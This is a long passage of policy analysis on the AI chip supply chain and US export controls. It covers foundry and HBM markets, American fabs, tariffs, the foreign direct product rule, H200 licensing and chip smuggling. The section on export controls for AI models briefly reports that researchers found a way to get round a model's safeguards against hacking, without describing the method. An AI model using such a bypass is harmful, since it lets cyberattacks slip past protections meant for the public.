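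Samsung had 5.9% of foundry revenue and SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The two companies are much closer in revenue than in technology, because the figures include cheap chips for cars and household appliances as well as advanced processors. The figures also leave out the processors Intel makes for itself.

China's foundries have added much capacity for older chips, but their market share has fallen. SMIC and its two largest Chinese rivals together had 8.5% in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The AI boom has concentrated growth in advanced processors. TSMC's advanced processes, those of 7 nm and below, brought in 79% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026).

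TSMC's size helps it stay ahead. A 2 nm fab costs $25–35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026), and few companies have enough customers to fill one. TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, while SMIC's revenue for the year would be about $12 billion at its second-quarter rate. TSMC also makes a larger number of advanced wafers than anyone else, so its engineers see more defects and have more chances to find their causes.

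### Who makes the equipment

TSMC buys its machines from a small group of Dutch, American and Japanese companies, most of which specialise in a few steps.

| Step | Leading companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon | Netherlands; Japan |
| Coating and developing the resist | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Depositing films | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
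| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | United States |

None of these countries could equip a leading-edge fab by itself. An American company would need a Dutch scanner, and ASML's customers need American machines to turn the printed pattern into a circuit and find the faults in it. Withholding one kind of machine can therefore stop a fab from expanding even if it can get all the others. But the United States can't count on being the only supplier of every machine it makes, because Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in deposition and etching.

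### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM memory dies. The manufacturer thins them, makes tiny vertical holes through each one and fills the holes with metal to carry signals. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that controls the stack. One bad die or connection can spoil the stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only about 89% of the stacks will work.

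SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). One quarter earlier, SK Hynix had led Samsung by 37 percentage points. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these figures on regional export statistics, so they are approximate. SK Hynix had run into delays with HBM4, the newest generation. Leadership in HBM can evidently change within a year, though so far it has only moved from one South Korean company to another.

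China is stronger in memory as a whole than in HBM. Its largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Wong and Plummer suggest that Chinese companies have made better progress in memory than in processors partly because memory chips follow common standards, so a buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. An HBM stack is harder to make than a standard DRAM chip, and Huawei still can't get enough HBM.

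Packaging is the last difficult step. The size of the interposer limits how many logic dies and HBM stacks fit in a package. TSMC's largest interposer in mass production is 5.5 times the area that a scanner can expose at once. For 2028, TSMC plans one 14 times the exposure area, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. 周 reports that more than 98% of the 5.5-times packages work. High yields matter especially at this stage because a failed package can waste several expensive dies and all the memory beside them.

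Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges instead of a single large interposer. In November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to publicly commit to using it for its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. The companies did not say which chips would use it, how many or when. If Intel can do this work in volume, American designers will have a second source for a step that has often limited the supply of AI chips.

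### Leading-edge production on American soil

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made chips in volume since late 2024, using a process called N4. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, AMD's chief executive said the company had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona, and Tim Cook said Apple expected more than 100 million chips from the state in 2026. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) warns against comparing the two numbers, because a wafer holds many more small chips than large ones.

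TSMC's Arizona fabs are still well behind its fabs in Taiwan. Wong and Plummer date TSMC's first commercial 3 nm production to early 2023, and the second Arizona fab is due to start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, more than four years later. Nvidia's current Rubin processors use a 3 nm process, so the fab now running in Phoenix can't make them. 周 reports that a third fab could start as early as 2028. It will use 2 nm and more advanced processes. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in Taiwan at the end of 2025.

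The gap may narrow. TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below to be in the United States by 2030, according to a Taiwanese press report cited in Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). The second Arizona fab is also a year ahead of schedule. But TSMC plans to open 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, not all of them in the United States. Taiwan would therefore still have most of the company's advanced production.

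Intel makes its newest chips in the United States, using its 18A process (roughly 2 nm class) at plants in Arizona and Oregon. TechSpot put their combined output at about 30,000 wafers a month in July 2026. Intel has used most of this capacity for its own laptop and server processors. On 18 November its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A but did not name it. The customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which is still in early production, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026).

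Tan also said that 18A yields had reached 70%, up from a "horrible" level in March 2025, but didn't say how large the dies were or what counted as a working one. If the figure refers to dies of one square centimetre, the yield formula implies that only 0.7^8, or about 6%, of dies eight times as large would work. The 70% figure is also hard to reconcile with an analysts' estimate from July of about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a 70% yield would mean dies of about 3.6 square centimetres, much larger than those in Intel's laptop chips. Tan may have been using a stricter measure of yield. The announcement doesn't establish that Intel could make large AI processors cheaply.

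Intel's next process, 14A, is due to enter volume production for outside customers in 2029. The company's finance chief said in August that defects were falling faster than in any Intel process since 22 nm, which dates from the early 2010s. Capacity is a more immediate problem. Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of space (James 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

Samsung is further behind in the United States. Its first fab in Taylor, Texas, was due to begin trial operations in December 2026 and to make 2 nm chips for Tesla from 2027 under a $16.5 billion contract (Free Press Journal, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December*, 2026). Samsung planned to begin building a second fab there in November. It has reportedly reserved all of that fab's output for HBM base dies for AMD and Nvidia, with production due in 2030 (Al Bayan, *«سامسونغ»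 تخصّص مصنع تكساس الجديد لرقائق «إيه إم دي» و«إنفيديا»*, 2026).

Even then, AI chips made in the United States would depend on memory from abroad. The two South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and Wong and Plummer reported in 2023 that Micron, although American, made most of its memory overseas.

### Subsidies, tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, plus a tax credit for new plants. The government awarded TSMC up to $5 billion in loans and up to $6.6 billion in grants, with the grants covering about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend on three Arizona fabs. Samsung's award is worth up to $4.745 billion. In August 2025 the government converted most of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

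The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, but exempted those for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of the year, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the Commerce Department had still not published it by late August. The delay is understandable, since American AI companies would be among the first to pay if the exemption ended.

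The day after the proclamation, Washington announced a trade deal with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and most Taiwanese goods got a lower tariff. Hunnicutt reports in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and threatened companies that didn't build there with a tariff of about 100%.

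The deal links tariff relief to new factories. Investing News Network's *US, Taiwan to Invest US$250 Billion Into American Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that a Taiwanese company building a US plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the chip duty during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. The allowance is valuable only if Washington taxes chips widely. Lutnick said in September that a broad tariff was coming, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, but in late November the government still hadn't announced the rate, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

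It is hard to know how much of TSMC's expansion these policies caused. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the company's latest pledge. International Business Times' *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that TSMC points to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations could be true, because customers who fear tariffs or a crisis over Taiwan have reason to ask for American capacity.

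### Two leads that ended

American companies dominated the early DRAM market but lost it to Japan in the 1980s. Intel, which had become known for DRAM, left that market in 1985. The National Academies attribute Japan's wider success in chipmaking partly to cheap finance for new fabs and a government-funded programme in which chipmakers worked closely with their equipment suppliers.

In 1987 the US government and 14 chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that aimed to restore American manufacturing technology. The government contributed $500 million over five years, and the companies matched it. By the mid-1990s SEMATECH had met its technical targets using American-made equipment, and US companies were regaining market share. SEMATECH's own board attributed the recovery to the partnership with the government, but the boom in Intel's personal computer processors also helped.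 US companies did not regain the lead in memory, which passed from Japan to South Korea.

Intel had the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in the early 2010s but lost its lead through its own technical choices. Its 10 nm process, planned for 2016, didn't reach volume production until 2019, about a year after TSMC began selling chips from its roughly equivalent 7 nm process. Intel had tried to fit in many more transistors with DUV scanners, which required complicated multipatterning that hurt its yields. Although Intel had put billions of dollars into ASML in 2012, partly to speed up EUV, TSMC used EUV in mass production about four years before Intel did.

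*Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025) attributes Intel's decline to managers who displaced its engineering culture and to a conflict between its own products and its work for other chip designers. TSMC had no products of its own to favour, so it could make chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD at the same time, and their orders paid for each new process.

In both cases the challengers could get the best equipment of their day. Japanese chipmakers had Nikon and Canon, and TSMC bought from the same suppliers as Intel. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so to repeat TSMC's success it would need a Chinese-made EUV machine or another way to make much denser chips.

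## How export controls turn the lead into leverage

SMIC can't buy an EUV machine from ASML because the Dutch government won't license the sale, and Chinese companies can't order their best AI chips from TSMC because American law blocks such orders. Neither ASML nor TSMC is American, but Washington can influence what they sell because nearly every advanced factory uses American technology and because allied governments have agreed to restrict some sales themselves.

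### How Washington stops a sale between two foreign companies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and know-how that could strengthen a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also announces how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while under "case-by-case review" an application has a real chance of approval.

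US export controls can apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a small share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product (FDP) rule can even cover products with no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* lists two main conditions. The product, or essential equipment in the factory that makes it, must result directly from certain American technology or software. The product must also be going to a country, company or use that the rule covers.

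Suppose a Chinese company designs a fast AI chip and sends the file to TSMC in Taiwan:

1. TSMC's factory uses American machines for etching and inspection, so the chip meets the condition about how it was made.
2. The chip is fast enough to be on the US control list.
3. The customer has its headquarters in China, which brings in the rule wherever the chip is going.
4. TSMC therefore needs a BIS licence to deliver the chip, and BIS presumes that it will refuse.

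If TSMC delivered the chip anyway, BIS could fine it or cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. The cutoff would be the more serious penalty, because TSMC couldn't run its factories for long without those supplies.

BIS can also target a company by name. A company on its Entity List can't receive controlled American goods without a licence, and for some companies a footnote extends this to foreign-made products. BIS first used the list this way on a large scale in 2020, when it expanded the FDP rule to cover chips made abroad for Huawei. But the list covers only the companies named on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites Honor, a phone business that Huawei sold to a government-backed group in 2020. Huawei reportedly moved some of its researchers there, and Honor, which BIS never listed, resumed buying American technology.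 In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change for a year from that November.

### Allied governments and chipmaking equipment

It is harder for the United States to claim authority over a Dutch scanner than over a Taiwanese chip, because ASML makes much of its machine with European technology. BIS addressed this in December 2024 with new rules. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) explains that a foreign machine can fall under them if it contains a chip made with American-derived tools. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so on paper the United States could claim authority over almost any chipmaking equipment in the world.

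The United States has chosen not to use all of its authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Its equipment rules exempt shipments from Japan (Timewell 2026) and the Netherlands, which had both introduced their own controls after negotiations with Washington. Since 2023, Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands has required them for ASML's more advanced DUV scanners. No EUV machine has gone to China. The Dutch government licensed one for a Chinese customer in 2018 but, after American pressure, didn't renew the licence. Each ally decides on its own companies' exports, but Washington can still apply the FDP rule if it finds those decisions too lenient.

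The United States and the Netherlands have had friction over who decides on export licences. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML scanner models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them in September 2024, so that ASML would apply in The Hague instead of Washington. This probably had little effect on which scanners reached China, but it mattered to the Dutch government, which didn't want another country regulating the Netherlands' most valuable company.

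Servicing is harder to settle. Chinese factories bought hundreds of DUV scanners legally, and those machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. The October 2022 rules stopped Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, wherever their employer was based, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could continue. US officials spent much of 2024 pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict this work. A servicing ban appeals to Washington because it could reduce China's existing production as well as its future growth. But it would also require ASML and Tokyo Electron to break commitments to their Chinese customers.

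American equipment makers have the opposite complaint, that they lose sales when US rules are stricter than Dutch or Japanese ones. A Chinese factory can then buy from Japan's Tokyo Electron the machine it can no longer buy from America's Lam Research.

South Korea is vulnerable because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China. For years BIS let them bring in American equipment under a general authorisation. In September 2025 it withdrew the authorisation, effective at the end of the year, so both companies needed further American permission to maintain their own plants.

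### Total processing performance

To control fast chips, BIS needs a definition of "fast" that designers can't easily get round. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which also underlies H100-equivalents:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For Nvidia's H100, 8-bit arithmetic gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the result is almost the same.

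| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

The original 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast and had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their arithmetic speed but had links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and controlled any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by die area, to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

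Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of less than half the new limit. Its very fast memory made it much better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP.

### October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

For decades the United States had tried to keep China a few generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them.

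BIS justified the controls more narrowly than Sullivan had, saying that China could use the chips to modernise its military, design weapons and carry out mass surveillance. The 2018 act permits controls for national security and foreign policy, so a wish to stay ahead commercially would not be enough. Restraining China's military and keeping the largest possible lead are easy to combine as aims, because the same chips can train a chatbot or simulate a warhead, and because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages its companies to share technology with its armed forces. But a policy aimed at weapons could allow sales to a Chinese online shop that a policy aimed at the largest possible lead would have to block.

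By late 2024 BIS was also openly trying to hold back China's chip industry. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes Beijing's goal of an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a military threat in itself. The new rules covered more kinds of equipment and restricted HBM for the first time, again relying on the FDP rule to reach the South Korean suppliers. A companion rule added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List. Huawei's continuing shortage of HBM suggests that the restriction has had some effect, and the Congressional Research Service notes that China has reportedly pressed Washington to relax it.

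In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls to the rest of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could trade advanced chips largely without licences. For China, Russia and other adversaries, licence applications were presumed to be denied. Most countries fell in between, and each faced a limit on the total computing power it could import, not counting chips sent to approved data centres. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced American models.

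Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and from countries in the middle group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal took effect 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS kept one important part of the old rule, the worldwide reach of the FDP rule for advanced chips.

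### The H20 reversals and the H200 rule

The Trump administration's policy on chips for China has changed several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said sales could resume, and in August it approved them on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal problems, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge for licences.

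According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said officials should have compared the H20 with the best chip China could make in large numbers. He wanted a limit that would stay just ahead of that chip. This test makes sense if the aim is to limit China's computing power, because a chip that is old by American standards can still be a large improvement for a Chinese buyer.

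The next decision failed that test. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% payment to the government. The H200's peak speed is about six times that of the H20 and about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950.

BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves chips to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The limit on TPP is just above the MI325X's 20,920, so BIS seems to have chosen it to fit that chip. The exporter must also certify that:

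- sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them;
- total shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment.

The laboratory test also lets the government collect its 25%, which isn't in the rule itself. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they could otherwise go straight to China. Because they must stop in the United States for testing, they incur the 25% import duty that the administration introduced at the same time (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). An import duty also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

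As a side effect of the policy, a Chinese company may get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, while BIS still presumes that it will refuse one to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

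Supporters of the sales say that the H200 is well behind Nvidia's newest chips and that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than on Huawei's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Opponents base their case on the 2018 act. In a letter described in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that it requires the government to restrict anything that would contribute significantly to a rival's military potential. The Justice Department itself had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications".

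Tang and Tran doubt that the sales will create lasting dependence, because Beijing controls imports too. It has reportedly allowed some companies to buy foreign chips only if they also buy a minimum number of Chinese ones. China could use the H200s to get through its current shortage while it builds up its own production. Tang and Tran also ask what the controls are now for, since capping China's abilities, slowing their growth and keeping China as a customer call for different rules. Much of the case for selling depends on a separate dispute over whether restrictions speed up China's chip industry.

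### Chips approved and chips delivered

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public the Commerce Department's data on how many licences BIS had granted. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,000, or about 26%.

The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. If every approved chip had arrived, China would have gained at least 870,000 H100e.

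Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Neither Nvidia nor the government has published how many were delivered in total.

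Approval figures have misled people before. In 2021 the same committee revealed that BIS had approved licences worth almost $103 billion for sales to Huawei and SMIC in about six months. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports BIS's reply that the approvals alone showed little about what the two companies received. The 879,000 figure is good evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power China gained. Beijing's restrictions may explain the low deliveries as much as Washington's do.

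### Bills before Congress

Members of both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require licences for exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The administration would also have to notify Congress before such exports, and Congress could block them (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), despite opposition from within the White House. In June Mast proposed similar licence requirements as an amendment to another bill.

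The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over the use of American chips through the cloud. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report which country they are in, and Nvidia opposes it. In April the committee approved more export control bills, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reports that companies were already worried about new limits on chipmaking tools. Such limits would renew the dispute with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell many of those tools.

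None of these bills was law in early December 2026. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, the Chip Security Act was among several export control bills that had gained momentum in November, and Congress might include the Act in the annual defence bill expected to pass in December.

### From chips to models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They share the same underlying technology, but Fable is for the general public and has more safeguards. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned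 of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it never leaves the country.

Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the scope of the order and says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers had discovered the method, which Anthropic said had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A separate single-source report said officials also feared that a group linked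 to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the government never raised this.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious use, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Even with the requirement lifted, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government before offering Mythos to more partners at home and abroad.

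Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identify two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the 2018 act to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use an item. The lawyers accept that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives some support to the second ground, but the government had never before used that ground to restrict every foreigner in the world, including citizens of allied countries.

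The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the model stays on American servers and the user receives only its answers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacks authority over remote use, since Congress would hardly need to grant that authority if BIS already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The legal question remained unresolved after the controls were lifted.

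The published rules on models have since weakened, because the November 2026 rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also removed its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight note. The government can still send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received, but developers have no published threshold for when to expect one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such letters could in effect become a rule that nobody had debated.

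For allied countries, a control on models can be more disruptive than one on chips. A chip that has been delivered keeps working even if the US later tightens its controls, while a company can withdraw access to a model in an evening. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that allies should negotiate guarantees of access, because they increasingly need advanced models to defend their own computer networks. They also recommend keeping a reserve of open-weight models, which a country can run on its own machines. Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models, so American controls on models could lead allies to rely more on China.

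## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies have obtained much of their best computing power without an American licence by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries. Smuggling has always broken US law, but renting seemed legal until November 2026. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that renting supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22%, according to Mint.

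### How a restricted server reaches China

Smugglers mostly deal in whole servers. Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to cloud companies and data centres. According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls but sees very little of what happens after that. A smuggler therefore needs a company outside China that a computer maker will accept as a genuine customer.

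In October 2026, American prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. They allege that the conspirators bought the servers with false documents about who would use them, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore, and then sent them on to China. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur before a buyer based in China received it, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024.

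Countries along the smuggling routes have different laws. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. On 15 October 2026 its customs officers stopped 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the shipper had declared as electrical components. Officials blamed a syndicate behind five such attempts, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it has charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. Selling the chips is legal in China, where they can fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

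Inspections may not be enough to catch smugglers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with links to the server maker Supermicro. According to the indictment, an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When an American export officer came to inspect the servers that December, the intermediary allegedly presented dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real machines.

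The Supermicro and Earthmade cases have not yet led to convictions. In a smaller case, the Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration.

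### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute at the time. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on sales inside it.

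The first estimate starts from cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%. At 25%, the total would be about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI then allows for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never reached China, which lowers its median estimate to 530,000.

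The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for companies that arranged their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000. The ranges for both years are wide because journalists spoke to only a few dozen dealers.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the method. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and assuming that 10% of smuggled chips are detected, rather than 80%, makes the result eight times larger. The Supermicro case and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed also account for almost 90% of the chips in the first estimate, and no court has ruled on either.

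Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, put the total at 452,000 H100e. But that estimate started from an earlier one by CNAS, and Epoch AI also used CNAS's figures for dealers, so the agreement between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it seems.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because smugglers have much more reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia than servers arriving in China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trade figures can also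 disagree for innocent reasons, such as when only one country counts goods in transit.

The amounts traced in public documents are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of $13.4 million. It also searched Chinese purchasing contracts, and its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as one item in a large order. These purchases are unusually well documented, and some of the buyers have links to China's defence industry.

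### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI bases its figure for Megaspeed on the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100 equivalents. Its model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

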